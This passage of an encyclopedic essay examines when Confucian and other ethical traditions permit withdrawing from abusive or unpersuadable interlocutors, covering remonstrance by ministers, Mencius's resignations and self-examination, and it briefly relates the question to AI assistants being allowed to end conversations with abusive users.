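# When ethical traditions permit withdrawing from an abusive or hopeless interlocutor

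## What it means to withdraw, and from whom

Several ethical traditions that praise patience also set limits to it. Confucian, Buddhist, Stoic, Jewish and Christian writers considered when a person may stop advising, teaching or correcting someone who answers with insults or does not listen, and they reached different conclusions. An *interlocutor* is the person one is speaking with, such as a ruler, a pupil, a friend or a stranger. *Withdrawal* is any deliberate step back from an interlocutor, from silence on one matter to ending the relationship. Companies that build AI assistants now face a similar problem with their users.

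A Chinese story from the seventh century BC illustrates most of the difficulties. Duke Mu, who ruled the western state of Qin, wanted to take the distant state of Zheng by surprise, and he asked a retired courtier named Jian Shu how to do it. Jian Shu told him not to try. According to *The Duke of Qín Ignores Good Advice*, a modern retelling, he argued that the army would have to march a long way across the territory of Jin, a stronger state, so it could not arrive fast enough to catch Zheng unprepared, and that the march would provoke Jin to fight. The duke was furious because he had asked how to attack, not whether to, and he sent his generals anyway.

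In the *Zuozhuan*, the early chronicle that preserves the story, Jian Shu weeps as the army leaves. The duke sends him a message asking what he knows, and saying that if he had died at an ordinary age, the trees on his grave would have grown thick by now.

The duke had ignored Jian Shu and then insulted him. The old man might have been justified in having nothing more to do with the duke because no argument was going to work, or because of the insult alone. He might also have thought that anyone who kept counselling the duke would share the blame for the deaths, or that only a departure would shock the duke into reconsidering. A person could accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest, and they do not all justify leaving at the same time or cutting off contact to the same extent.

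### The abusive and the hopeless

*Forbearance* means continuing to deal well with someone who treats one badly or does not listen. These are separate faults, but they are easy to confuse because a person who is shouting also seems impossible to persuade.

Duke Mu could still be persuaded. Zheng had warning of the attack, so the generals turned back, and on the way home Jin's troops ambushed them at Xiao and killed many of their men. When the generals presented themselves for punishment, the duke answered, "It is I who should be punished", because he had refused Jian Shu's advice. He changed his mind only after the defeat, too late for the men who died. But he could not have learned from the defeat that he had rejected good advice if Jian Shu had never given it.

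The opposite case appears in *魯語上*, a chapter of speeches from the state of Lu in the *Guoyu*, another early Chinese collection. Duke Zhuang of Lu had the pillars of an ancestral temple painted red and its rafters carved. A master craftsman named Qing objected that the founders of a ruling house leave their descendants an example to keep them from wrongdoing, and that the late duke had been frugal where this one was extravagant. Duke Zhuang replied mildly that he only wanted to make the place beautiful. Qing answered that the work did the duke no good and damaged the virtue he had inherited, but the duke did not listen. In the preceding entry, an adviser objects to a journey to the state of Qi, and the duke goes anyway. Both exchanges are civil. Two refusals are little evidence of a man's whole character, but they suggest that a third speech about display or propriety would have achieved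 nothing.

*Abuse* is conduct that treats the speaker with contempt or cruelty, beyond anger at what the speaker has said or done. It comes in degrees, and a single insult sent in a rage, like Duke Mu's, is a mild case. Further speech is *futile* when it has no reasonable prospect of doing good, and a "hopeless" interlocutor is one with whom speech is futile. A speaker can observe abuse directly but has to predict futility.

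The *Han Feizi*, a handbook of statecraft from the third century BC, contains something close to this distinction. *THE TEN FAULTS*, one of its chapters, lists errors that ruin rulers, and three of the ten concern ministers' criticism. One is to travel far from the palace while "despising the remonstrances of your ministers". Another is to be in the wrong, ignore loyal ministers and insist on one's own way. The third is to be discourteous abroad and fail to learn from criticism at home. The chapter thus lists contempt for advisers separately from failure to heed them, and warns that the first puts a ruler in grave personal danger and the second ruins his reputation. The warning is meant for rulers, though, and a minister could learn from it what his master was risking but not whether to stay.

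### Degrees of withdrawal

Jian Shu was retired and had no post to resign, and in the retelling he breaks off no relationship. He tells his son, whom the duke has conscripted, to fight loyally and bravely, and promises to come for his remains. If he withdraws at all, it is only by not arguing the matter with the duke again.

The smallest step in withdrawing is *silence on one matter*, in which the speaker drops a subject and carries on with everything else. Silence looks like consent, so an adviser who stops objecting to a war without explaining why may leave the ruler believing that the adviser now supports it.

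*Refusing one request* differs from silence because it withholds help rather than criticism. If the duke had asked Jian Shu to plan the route, Jian Shu could have declined and still told the duke exactly what he thought of the expedition. The reverse is much more common in large organisations, where people stop voicing criticism but keep helping.

*Ending a conversation* stops discussion of every subject for the time being, as when a guest goes home or a teacher dismisses a pupil for the day. Both parties can still meet tomorrow on the same terms. *Ending a relationship* removes the presumption that they will do so. When a minister resigns or emigrates, or a friend stops answering letters, one side would have to act to resume the relationship.

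The steps are ordered roughly by how hard they are on the person left behind, but context can reverse the order. Refusing a single request from someone in danger may do more harm than ending a friendship with someone who is safe. Any of the four steps can also leave a way back open or close it. A friend who says "not until you apologise" has ended the relationship but given the other person a condition they can meet to resume it, while a friend who simply disappears has offered no such condition.

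### Four grounds for leaving

Most of the traditions have counterparts to the reasons Jian Shu might have given himself, referred to here as futility, insult, complicity, and the good of the person being left.

*Futility* as a ground is the claim that one may stop because speaking will do no good. Anyone who relies on it has to specify which good they have given up on. Jian Shu had no real prospect of stopping the expedition, but he had some prospect, as it turned out, of changing the duke. The interlocutor is also not always the only audience. The adviser who objected to Duke Zhuang's journey asked what later generations would see if the record of the duke's acts lacked propriety. An argument of that sort keeps some of its point even if the duke ignores it, because other people will read it. Tired or frightened advisers will also tend to find the prospects poor because that conclusion is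 so convenient, and the only check on this is to have tried.

Someone who withdraws on the ground of *insult* leaves because of how the interlocutor treats them, even if the interlocutor is taking in every word. The argument for this ground is that a speaker does not have to put up with contempt in order to be useful. People often defend it by claiming that nobody learns from a person they despise, but even if true, that is an argument from futility, and Duke Mu is a counterexample to it. A strict believer in forbearance will deny that insult is any reason to leave, since forbearance consists of dealing well with people who treat one badly. Whether insult is a ground in its own right or only evidence for some other ground is probably the deepest disagreement in the subject.

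*Complicity* is sharing in a wrong by staying and serving the person who does it. It depends on how much one contributes to the wrong. A ruler's manners are irrelevant, and the hope of persuading him is largely irrelevant too, because a courteous ruler who listens attentively can still ask for help with a massacre. The generals who led the army to Xiao contributed a great deal to the disaster, while a retired man who had spoken against it contributed almost nothing. The natural response to complicity is to refuse the particular request. To justify leaving altogether, one must also show that one's ordinary service contributes to the wrong, for instance by lending the ruler respectability. The standard reply is that an adviser who stays can prevent something worse. This is sometimes true, but advisers who want to keep their posts have a strong motive to believe it.

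The remaining ground is *the good of the person left*. A departure may teach what words could not, or deprive the interlocutor of an occasion to behave badly. This ground can apply even when speech is futile, because someone who has stopped listening to arguments may still notice that a person has left. For it to hold, the interlocutor has to notice the departure and understand the reason for it, and there has to be some evidence that they will. Duke Mu's story supplies no such evidence, because a military defeat changed his mind, not a departure. This ground is also the most open to self-deception, since a person who leaves in anger can always decide afterwards that it was for the other's own good.

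Real cases mix these grounds, and can give an adviser reasons both to stay and to leave. Suppose a ruler takes one piece of advice in five but keeps robbing his neighbours. The adviser can't justify leaving on the ground that speech is futile, but is complicit in the robbery, and more so with every month of useful service.

### Why the question now arises for AI assistants

Chatbot use is still rising in the United States, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* gives the Pew figure as 49% of adults, up from 33% two years earlier. Some of these users are abusive, and some keep pressing for something after the assistant has refused it. For a long time, an assistant could withdraw only by refusing. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It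 Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation, and that since November 2026 it has also forbidden users to subject its models to sustained and needless cruelty. Someone now has to decide when an assistant should end a conversation.

In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable reported that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, as quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*. The Ukrainian report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, from 24 Канал, explains that Searchable analysed 8 million messages that users had written between September 2025 and September 2026 and shared voluntarily. News reports call the study a survey, although Searchable did not ask people about their habits. Of every 10,000 words that people addressed to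 the chatbots, 19.1 were derogatory.

The method makes a large difference. When Bitkom, the German IT industry association, asked 1,005 people directly, only 6% said they had ever insulted an AI bot (9% of the men and 3% of the women), according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Some of the gap probably comes from people forgetting or not admitting what they typed. Some also comes from what was counted, since Searchable included swearing and Bitkom asked only about insults. The two studies also covered different countries, and people who volunteer their chat logs are not a random sample of users. The 33% is best read as the share of people who lose their temper with a chatbot at least once in a year. It doesn't show how many are abusive in the sense defined above, because someone who swore once at a wrong answer is counted the same as someone who degraded a chatbot for a month.

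葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure by the chatbot, such as ignoring an instruction, inventing an answer or misunderstanding the request. Another 8% came after it had refused on safety grounds or lectured the user. About three in five hostile messages therefore resemble Duke Mu's outburst, in that the person wanted one thing, got another and became angry. Nothing in that suggests they would ignore a better answer. In most of these cases the insult also points to a real mistake by the chatbot.

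### Different roles

The resemblance is limited because a minister, a monk, a dinner guest and an assistant have different roles. Applying a rule made for one of them to another requires an argument.

*Remonstrance* (Chinese *jian*) is respectful, direct criticism of a superior, parent or friend, meant to correct them. In the early Chinese histories it is closely tied to office. In *Remonstrance in Eastern Zhou Historiography*, Schaberg (2015) observes that the remonstrances in the *Zuozhuan* and *Guoyu* are normally speeches at court on official policy, and that they tend to judge present conduct by the lessons of the past. Craftsman Qing's complaint about the red pillars follows that pattern closely. A minister who speaks in this way is doing his job, and if he stops, people outside the conversation may suffer.

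A Buddhist monk teaches laypeople and also lives on their gifts, so when he withdraws from a household, it loses a teacher and he loses some of his support. A dinner guest owes the host courtesy for the evening and can go home. An AI assistant, unlike either of them, answers anyone who opens a conversation.

Because of these differences, the same ground for leaving can be strong in one role and weak in another. A guest may reasonably leave over a remark that would be a poor reason for a minister to resign, because nobody's safety depends on the guest staying. Complicity is a strong reason for a minister who carries out the ruler's orders to resign, but hardly a reason for someone eating the ruler's dinner to leave. Applying a rule from one role to another requires finding the reason behind it and showing that the reason still holds. Anyone who wants an assistant to leave a conversation as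 freely as a guest leaves a party must first show that the user does not need it to stay.

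## Confucian ministers who remonstrate and then leave

Early Confucian writers discussed withdrawal mostly through the case of the minister, and together they developed something close to a procedure. The minister speaks, speaks again, concludes that the ruler will not listen, and leaves in a way that allows him to return. According to their disciples, both Confucius (551–479 BC) and his most influential follower, Mencius (fourth century BC), left posts because their advice was ignored. The texts disagree about several of the steps, mostly because ministers have different ties to their rulers.

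### The duty to speak

In the Confucian tradition, a minister who disapproves of a policy must object to it before he may leave over it. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue on duties to parents and superiors, a disciple asks Confucius whether obeying one's father amounts to filial piety. Appalled, Confucius answers that in antiquity a king with seven ministers who would remonstrate kept his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that five were enough to save the prince of a state. In *Remonstrance*, an essay for history teachers, Andrew and LaFleur (2014) argue that readiness to speak up at any risk helped define a Chinese scholar-official. They add that the remonstrator appeals to principles the ruler already accepts, so he is reminding the ruler more than teaching him.

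Mencius thought that silence insulted the ruler. When a friend in the state of Qi accused him of disrespect for dodging a royal summons, he replied that nobody else in Qi ever talked to the king about humanity and right, because they privately thought him unworthy of such talk. "What disrespect could be greater than this?" he asks in *Mencius* (trans. Eno 2016). On this view, writing a ruler off as hopeless without having tried wrongs him.

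### Three remonstrances

The best-known rule about when to stop comes from the *Book of Rites*, a collection of texts on ritual and conduct. According to its chapter *Qu Li II*, which the Chinese Text Project provides in Chinese and English, a minister should not criticise his ruler openly. If he has remonstrated three times and the ruler still does not listen, he should leave.

The *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the terse court chronicle of the state of Lu, supplies a case. Its entry for the winter of 670 BC consists of the news that the Rong, a people hostile to the Chinese states, invaded the small state of Cao, and that one Cao Ji fled to Chen. Taken alone, that looks like a record of desertion. According to the Gongyang commentary, an early explanation of the *Annals*, Cao Ji was a minister who had warned his ruler that the Rong were numerous and had no sense of right, and had begged him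 not to face them in person. The ruler refused. Cao Ji remonstrated three times without success and then left, and the commentators add that gentlemen credited him with understanding what ministers and rulers owe each other. (The entries for the same year begin with the carved temple rafters that Craftsman Qing had objected to in Lu, and the commentators condemn those too.)

Neither text explains why the number is three, but a fixed number lets other people check whether a minister has met the requirement, instead of relying on a tired or frightened adviser's prediction that speaking again would be futile. It also means that nobody can demand a fourth objection. But the count doesn't reflect how well the minister spoke or how much was at stake. Three objections to a temple's decoration count the same as three objections to a massacre, and a minister who wants to leave could make all three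 in one morning.

Mencius apparently never required ministers to remonstrate a set number of times before leaving. One official in his book resigns after what seems to be a single rebuff. By Mencius's account, Confucius took longer to decide. He first demonstrated what good government could accomplish, and left only if the ruler had seen the results and still would not act, which is why he never stayed in a post for more than three years. A ruler's refusal to act on results he has seen for himself is much better evidence that staying is futile than his rejection of an argument.

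In emergencies, Mencius did not require people to remonstrate before leaving. In *Li Lou II*, a part of his book hosted by the Chinese Text Project, he says that high officers may leave the country when the ruler kills innocent scholars, and that scholars may move away when the ruler slaughters innocent common people. Each group ranks just above the victims, so its members can leave before the killing reaches them.

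### When office obliges a person to leave

Chi Wa, an official in Qi, gave up a post in a provincial town to become chief judge, which gave him opportunities to advise the king. After months in which he offered no advice, Mencius asked him whether no occasion had arisen. Chi Wa then remonstrated with the king, who rejected his advice, and Chi Wa resigned. People in Qi remarked that Mencius gave Chi Wa good advice but didn't seem to take any himself. Mencius answered that an official resigns when he cannot do his job, and an adviser resigns when the ruler ignores his advice. He had neither responsibility at the time, so he could stay or go as he thought best.

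Fang (2016), in *To Obey or Not to Obey?*, reads this as the ethics of a contract. The ruler pays the minister a salary for a particular service. If the minister cannot perform it, or the ruler has no use for it, the minister may end the arrangement on his own authority, and he must, because otherwise he is taking money for nothing. This explains why Chi Wa had to leave when the king would not listen, while Mencius was free to stay or go. It also fits Mencius's later statement that he never accepted his stipend in Qi.

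Fang connects the principle with *Analects* 11.24. In this passage from his collected sayings, Confucius defines a great minister as someone who serves his ruler according to what is right and retires when he can't. He was answering a question about two of his disciples, who worked for the Ji, a family that had taken over much of the power in Lu. Confucius would not call them great ministers. He said they merely filled posts, though they would not go along with the murder of a father or a ruler. A great minister therefore leaves much earlier than an ordinary official, who refuses the worst orders but otherwise keeps his job.

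Mencius gave his fullest account of the terms of service when a disciple asked him when gentlemen of old had agreed to take office. He described three situations:

- The ruler receives the gentleman with great respect and says that he will put his advice into practice. The gentleman serves. If the ruler turns out to have no intention of using the advice, he leaves, even if the courtesies are as good as ever.
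- The ruler is just as respectful but promises nothing about the advice. The gentleman still serves, and leaves when the courtesies become perfunctory.
- The gentleman is too weak from hunger to go out of his gate, and the ruler, ashamed to let him starve, offers support. He may accept, but only to stay alive.

A minister's reason for leaving thus depends on why he came. One who came because the ruler promised to listen leaves when advising him proves futile, while one who came because the ruler treated him well leaves when he is insulted. The second case suggests, but doesn't prove, that Mencius thought insult was a sufficient reason to leave, since the ruler wasn't following the advice anyway. When a ruler has promised nothing, his courtesy is the only sign that he may one day listen, so a minister who leaves over an insult may be leaving because he has lost hope of being heard.

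Confucius's departure from Lu can be read in the same two ways. He was minister of crime there, but the ruler ignored his counsel. After a state sacrifice his share of the roast meat failed to arrive, and he left the state without stopping to take off his ceremonial cap. Some people thought he left because of the meat. Mencius said that those who understood him knew it was because of the breach of ritual, and that Confucius had been willing to go over a minor offence. If so, he had probably had reason to leave for some time, and the missing meat gave him the occasion.

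### Those who may not leave

When King Xuan of Qi asked Mencius about ministers, he asked which kind the king meant. Mencius explained that ministers from other families remonstrate when the ruler errs, and resign if he keeps repeating the error and will not listen. Ministers from the ruler's own family remonstrate over grave errors, and depose him if he will not listen. The king flushed, and Mencius told him not to be upset, since the king had asked and he had not dared to answer indirectly.

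In this dialogue, at least, Mencius gives each kind of minister a different last step. Ministers related to the ruler depose him, other ministers leave, and neither group has to wait for the other. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century commentator whose readings became standard, explained that a relative has no right to leave, because the ruler's ancestors are his ancestors too and he cannot sit and watch their temple fall. An outsider can go elsewhere, so he has no need to rebel. Andrew and LaFleur, however, quote the sentence about deposing the ruler as if it applied to ministers in general. They also cite the translator Irene Bloom for a single sequence, which Mencius does not give here, in which ministers remonstrate, then quit the court, and the royal kin depose the ruler as a last resort.

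A son can neither leave his parents nor depose them. In the *Qu Li*, the rule for sons comes directly after the rule for ministers. If a son has remonstrated with his parents three times and they still do not listen, he follows them with loud crying and tears. The Chinese could mean either that he joins in what they are doing or only that he goes after them, pleading. The child also stays in *Analects* 4.18, which mentions neither three attempts nor tears. Confucius tells the child to remonstrate gently, stay respectful if the parents are not inclined to listen, and work hard for them without complaint.

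A son may not leave his father, but he must still remonstrate when his father is at fault. In *『白虎通義』諫諍篇について*, a study of the *Baihu tongyi*'s chapter on remonstrance, Maekawa (2001) reports earlier scholars' finding that this duty changed from gently helping a father see his fault, in the *Analects* and the *Mencius*, to sternly correcting him by the time of the *Classic of Filial Piety*.

Mencius doubted that sons should use even mild remonstrance. His friend Kuang Zhang had urged his own father to be good, and they fell out so badly that his father would not let him come near. Everyone in the country called Kuang Zhang unfilial. Mencius defended him, but said that reproof is for friends and does the greatest harm to the affection between father and son. Failed remonstrance does more damage when neither side can end the relationship.

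Holding office can also oblige a person to stay. When raiders approached the town where the philosopher Zengzi taught, he left and came back after they had gone. When raiders approached Wei, where Confucius's grandson Zisi was a minister, Zisi stayed, asking who would help the prince guard the state if he left. Mencius held that each man would have acted as the other did if they had swapped positions. A minister may leave a ruler who won't listen to him, but not merely because the ruler is in danger.

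### Leaving slowly

Mencius eventually had to follow his own advice and resign. The king of Qi made him a high adviser in about 315 BC, and soon afterwards Qi invaded the neighbouring state of Yan. A courtier had asked Mencius in private whether Yan ought to be attacked, and Mencius had said yes, but he later protested that he had never said Qi should be the one to attack. Eno thinks Mencius came to see his appointment as a way of using his reputation to support the war. If so, he resigned at least as much to avoid complicity as because his advice was futile. The king offered him a house in the capital and ten thousand measures of grain to support his disciples. Mencius refused, reasoning that a man who wanted wealth would hardly resign a paid post to accept the grain.

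When Mencius left Qi, he took three nights to get past Zhou, a town outside the capital district. A man named Yin Shi complained that Mencius was unperceptive if he had failed to see that the king would never be a great ruler, and was after money if he had seen it and come anyway. Yin Shi also asked why he was leaving so slowly. Mencius answered that three nights had felt too fast, because the king might still change his ways, and if he did he would certainly send for him. Mencius did not really want to go home until he had passed Zhou and no messenger had come. He did not want to be like the petty courtiers who leave in a rage when a ruler rejects their advice and travel all day to get as far away as they can.

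Confucius left Qi in such a hurry that he set off as soon as he had rinsed his rice, but he left Lu slowly because that was how one should leave one's parents' country. Mencius came from the small state of Zou and had no such tie to Qi. He said he left Qi slowly because he still had hope.

Mencius did not accept every invitation to return. When a visitor came to him at Zhou, hoping to keep him in Qi for the king's sake, Mencius leaned on his armrest and said nothing until the man took offense and asked to be excused from ever seeing him again. Mencius then pointed out that an earlier duke had always kept someone at Zisi's side to make sure Zisi stayed, and that nobody was treating Mencius that well. Neither a stipend nor a well-meaning visitor was evidence that the king had changed his mind about Mencius's advice.

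Mencius told another disciple that he had decided at his first audience to resign eventually, and that he had never intended to stay long. That is hard to reconcile with this story, in which he watches the road for a messenger. Perhaps he went on hoping against his own judgement, or perhaps he preferred to give his critics the hopeful version. Eno regards the portrait of Mencius as broadly true to life and finds in it a man prone to rationalising his own conduct.

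Ritual could keep a minister's return possible more reliably than the pace at which he left. King Xuan asked Mencius how a ruler must behave if his former ministers are to wear mourning for him. Mencius described a ruler who has followed his minister's advice, to the people's benefit. When the minister has cause to leave, the ruler has him escorted across the border, sends word ahead to recommend him, and waits three years before taking back his land and house. Mencius said that rulers of his own day instead try to arrest the minister, make trouble for him wherever he goes, and confiscate his land the day he leaves. He called such a ruler "a robber and an enemy", to whom nobody owes mourning. The three-year wait matters most for recall because the minister still has a home to return to.

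The *Qu Li* sets out duties for an officer who leaves his state. He leaves his sacrificial vessels in the state with a colleague. Once across the border, he prepares a place for an altar, faces the country he has left, and wails. He dresses in white, does not trim his nails or beard, and tells no one that he is innocent. After three months he returns to his usual clothes.

Han-dynasty scholars turned the waiting into a formal stage. The *Baihutong*, a digest of court discussions of the classics held in AD 79, has the minister wait outside the capital (at the border, in other accounts) for up to three years after his third failed remonstrance, while the ruler keeps paying his salary. If the ruler sends him a complete jade ring, he returns, and if the ring is broken, he leaves for good. The wait gives the ruler time to reconsider, so if the ruler has already done what the minister opposed,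 the minister leaves at once. The scholars called the period "waiting for banishment" and explained that the phrase spares the ruler by making the minister look guilty.

That phrase, the officer's silence about his innocence, and Confucius's exit over a piece of meat all protect the ruler's reputation. The ruler can still learn from the departure because he has already heard the reason for it three times in private. Since the public hasn't heard it, he has no public quarrel to win and can probably change his mind more easily, but his subjects lose a warning they might have used.

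### Three humane men

*Analects* 18.1 is a hard test for the pattern of remonstrating and then leaving. It concerns three men at the court of Zhòu, the last Shang king, whom later tradition remembered as a monster. The Viscount of Wei left him, the Viscount of Ji became his slave, and Bigan remonstrated and died for it. Confucius called all three humane.

According to tradition, the Viscount of Wei, the Viscount of Ji and Bigan were all relatives of the last Shang king. By Mencius's rule for royal kin, they should have deposed him, but none of them did. The Viscount of Wei left, which Zhu Xi says a relative has no right to do. Bigan stayed too long by the *Qu Li*'s rule for ministers.

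One possible answer is that the rules were never meant to be absolute. Mencius, defending his own resignation, said that the sages took different paths towards the same goal of humanity, and asked why they should all have to act alike. Eno describes a Confucian doctrine of "timeliness", which holds that every ethical rule has exceptions and that a sage's judgement of the particular situation is the final authority. But this defence seems to permit everything, because if leaving, becoming a slave and dying were all right, it is hard to say what would have been wrong.

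None of the three men in the passage helped the king. The Viscount of Ji, who in later accounts pretended to be mad, stopped serving him without leaving. So the passage requires refusing to be complicit. Remonstrating and then leaving is one way to refuse, and it takes comparatively little sacrifice for a person with somewhere to go.

Some later writers held ministers to a standard closer to Bigan's. In *Li jie*, a chapter of the Han anthology *Shuoyuan*, Confucius passes some defeated men of Chen who are repairing a city gate for their conquerors, and he does not salute them. He explains that it is unwise not to know that one's state has fallen, disloyal to know it and not contend, and a failure of integrity to be loyal and not die for it. A minister who gave three warnings and then moved to the next state would not meet this standard. Andrew and LaFleur use the term *jiansi*, risking one's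 life in remonstrance, for the most extreme form of the duty. Emperor Wu of the Han, for example, gave the historian Sima Qian a choice between death and castration for his views on how to deal with a group of nomads.

Political geography probably contributed to the change. Mencius could cross a border and offer his services to a rival court, and a ruler who lost good men that way had reason to worry. After the state of Qin conquered the others in 221 BC, an official could still retire to his village, but he usually had no other ruler to serve.

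### Whether leaving abandons the people

Chunyu Kun, a courtier in Qi, challenged Mencius, apparently as Mencius was leaving. He said that Mencius had been one of the state's highest ministers but was resigning before he had done any good for the ruler or the people, and asked whether a humane man would do that. He added that Lu had once lost a great deal of territory despite having several worthy men at court, so perhaps worthy men were of no use to a state.

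Mencius replied with the career of a minister named Boli Xi. The state of Yu did not use him and perished. Duke Mu of Qin, who later ignored Jian Shu, did use him and became the leading lord of his time. On this argument, the people benefit when a ruler acts on good advice, so they lose nothing when an adviser he ignores leaves. Mencius also thought that serving a bad ruler ably harms the people. He said that officials who boasted of filling such a ruler's treasury or winning his wars were what earlier ages had called thieves of the people. He had already answered Yin Shi's complaint by saying that he could not simply abandon the king. He said he hoped every day that the king would use his counsel, which would bring peace to the whole world.

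These replies are fair for an adviser but much less convincing for an administrator. Kong Juxin governed the town of Pinglu during a famine, when the old and weak were dying in ditches and thousands of the able-bodied had fled. He told Mencius the situation was beyond his control. Mencius asked whether a man who has agreed to tend someone else's cattle and sheep, and can find no pasture for them, should return them to their owner or stand and watch them die. Kong admitted he was at fault. When Mencius repeated the conversation to the king, the king said the fault was his own.

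Fang takes the comparison as a hint that Kong should have resigned, and notes that we can't know whether he did. But returning a herd saves the animals only if the owner has grass. Fang reports that the commentators Zhao Qi and Zhu Xi both understood Kong to be blaming the king's policies for the misery. If they were right, resigning would have left the hungry in the care of the king who had caused it. A governor who can get even one granary opened helps them more by staying, and in the story the admission of fault is what moved the king.

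Another of Mencius's arguments about position also fails to justify an official's resignation. He says that one should rush to separate people fighting in the same room, without stopping to tie up one's hair, but may shut the door if the fight is elsewhere in the village. This may excuse a private scholar for keeping out of politics, but an official is already involved, like someone in the same room as the fight.

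Liuxia Hui, a judge in Lu whose superiors dismissed him three times, makes the best Confucian case for staying. When someone asks him in *Analects* 18.2 why he does not leave, he answers that if he serves honestly he will be dismissed three times wherever he goes, and that if he is willing to serve dishonestly he has no need to leave his parents' country. Mencius ranked him among the sages because he could work for a corrupt ruler without losing his integrity, but also thought him undignified and did not want gentlemen to copy him. Liuxia Hui saw that leaving can be as futile as speaking if the next ruler is no better. Mencius himself never found a ruler who would put his whole programme into practice, and by Eno's account he spent the rest of his life as a teacher.

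## Confucian advice on friends, pupils and hostile speakers

The rule of three remonstrances applied to ministers and sons, but Confucian writers set no number for friends, teachers or people caught in a quarrel. These people have no post to resign, and they often have to decide whether to withdraw in the middle of a conversation. The advice for them is scattered through short sayings, and much of it is about working out who is at fault.

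### Examining oneself first

Mencius gave the fullest procedure. He imagined a man who treats a gentleman (*junzi*, a person of exemplary character) outrageously. In James Legge's translation, which the Chinese Text Project hosts, the gentleman responds in three steps:

1. He assumes that he brought the treatment on himself, by a lack of humaneness or of propriety.
2. If he has corrected both and the treatment continues, he suspects that he has not done his utmost for the other man.
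3. If he has done his utmost and it still continues, he concludes that the man is "utterly lost" and no different from a brute, and sees no reason to contend with a brute.

The virtue in the second step is *zhong*, which later came to mean loyalty. It is a separate check because someone can be kind and polite while making very little effort.

Translators disagree about what the gentleman does between the steps. In Eno's version he looks back and finds that he did act humanely. In Legge's he becomes "specially benevolent", meaning that he treats the man better and sees what happens. Legge's reading makes for a much better test, because the gentleman learns how the other man responds to a change in treatment instead of relying only on his own opinion of his conduct.

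In *When You Think It's Bad, It's Worse Than You Think*, Sarkissian defends the procedure as a correction for bias. He cites studies in which people tend to blame others' bad behaviour on character and their own on circumstances. People also need less evidence to conclude that someone has a bad trait than a good one, and once they conclude that the trait is bad, they stop looking for other explanations.

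Sarkissian compares the procedure to a strategy from game theory. In a repeated game where two players can each cooperate or defect, Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won a famous tournament, but it can fall to sixth place if moves misfire at random a tenth of the time, because one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it survives accidents better, although aggressive players can exploit it twice. Mencius's gentleman likewise pauses twice. Unlike the strategy, he never retaliates, but the comparison helps explain why the procedure has an end. Sarkissian thinks that giving people the benefit of the doubt has a "limited shelf life", because nobody can hold off blame indefinitely when the other person's behaviour doesn't change.

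Mencius makes withdrawal hard to justify. In *Li Lou I*, an earlier part of his book, he tells anyone whose love or courtesy goes unreturned to examine himself, without saying when to stop. He also claims that a completely sincere person has never failed to move others. Anyone who believed that would take each new insult as proof of his own insincerity and would never give up on the other person.

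Ooi, in *A Mencian Account of Resentment*, accepts self-examination as a first response to most injuries but not to atrocities. Asking a survivor of rape or a concentration camp what she did to provoke her treatment would be cruel and could force her to relive it. Self-examination suits rudeness and quarrels, where both people usually contributed to the problem.

The passage is a weak basis for ending contact with anyone. Even at the third step, the gentleman only stops contending, and Mencius doesn't tell him to leave. Mencius then says the gentleman's real worry is that he is not yet like Shun, a legendary sage king. In stories Mencius discusses elsewhere, Shun's father and brother set fire to a granary while he was on its roof and filled in a well while he was inside it, and Shun still treated his brother with affection.

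### The comparison with an animal

The obvious objection is that regarding someone as an animal removes any duty to give him reasons or a hearing. Comparing him to an animal also lets the gentleman privately answer an insult with a worse one and still think himself restrained.

One reply is that Mencius was describing the man's conduct, not his nature. He thought that only a small difference separates humans from animals, and that most people throw it away while the gentleman preserves it. In his parable of Ox Mountain, woodcutters and grazing cattle have stripped a hill bare, and visitors suppose it never had trees. He says people make the same mistake when they see a man behaving like an animal and suppose he never had the capacity to be good. He also said that a wicked man ("ugly" in Eno's translation) may still be fit to sacrifice to the Lord above if he fasts and bathes.

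Another reply is that the gentleman mainly gives up his own grievance. Lewis, in *Moral Anger in Classical Confucianism*, quotes the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun's view that for Confucians a person's standing depends on "one's own ethical qualities" and not on how others treat him. If so, an insult takes nothing from the gentleman and can't by itself be a reason to withdraw. Nelson, in *Recognition and Resentment in the Confucian Analects*, similarly argues that overcoming resentment requires recognising others asymmetrically, without waiting for them to do the same.

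These replies show that the man can recover and that the gentleman isn't taking revenge, but not that the man is getting what he is owed in the meantime. Ooi's work suggests that he isn't, at least among relatives. Mencius said elsewhere that a child who feels no resentment at a parent's grave fault is too distant. Ooi explains this with P. F. Strawson's idea of the objective attitude, in which one manages a person instead of holding him responsible, and which is a way of mistreating a loved one.

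Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, also considered comparing people to animals but rejected the idea. He wrote that he would like to class brawlers, who throw their lives away for a moment's anger, with the birds and beasts, but could not because they have human bodies and mostly share other people's likes and dislikes. Mencius's procedure doesn't need the comparison, because the gentleman can stop arguing once he has decided that the man is perverse. Sarkissian's quotation of Mencius's passage ends at that point, before the man is compared to an animal.

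### Advising a friend

Mencius considered reproof proper between friends, but Confucius had already limited it. When his disciple Zigong asks about friendship in *Analects* 12.23, Confucius tells him to advise a friend loyally and guide him well, to stop if it doesn't work, and not to bring disgrace on himself. Zigong often criticised people, and Confucius once remarked sarcastically that he himself had no time for that, so the advice to stop may have been meant for Zigong in particular.

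Another disciple, Ziyou, says more generally in *Analects* 4.26 that pestering a ruler brings disgrace and pestering friends makes them distant. The word for pestering, *shuo*, usually means doing something repeatedly. Someone who brings up a friend's drinking every time they meet will soon be invited less often, and will then be unable to help with the drinking or anything else.

Confucius therefore recommends silence on one matter while the friendship continues, which is the mildest form of withdrawal. His reason combines futility with something close to insult, although the adviser brings the disgrace on himself by carrying on. The advice works well for faults that mainly hurt the friend. If the friend is planning to cheat a business partner, dropping the subject protects the friendship and the adviser's dignity but does nothing for the partner, and Confucius doesn't tell Zigong what to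 do then.

### People one cannot speak with

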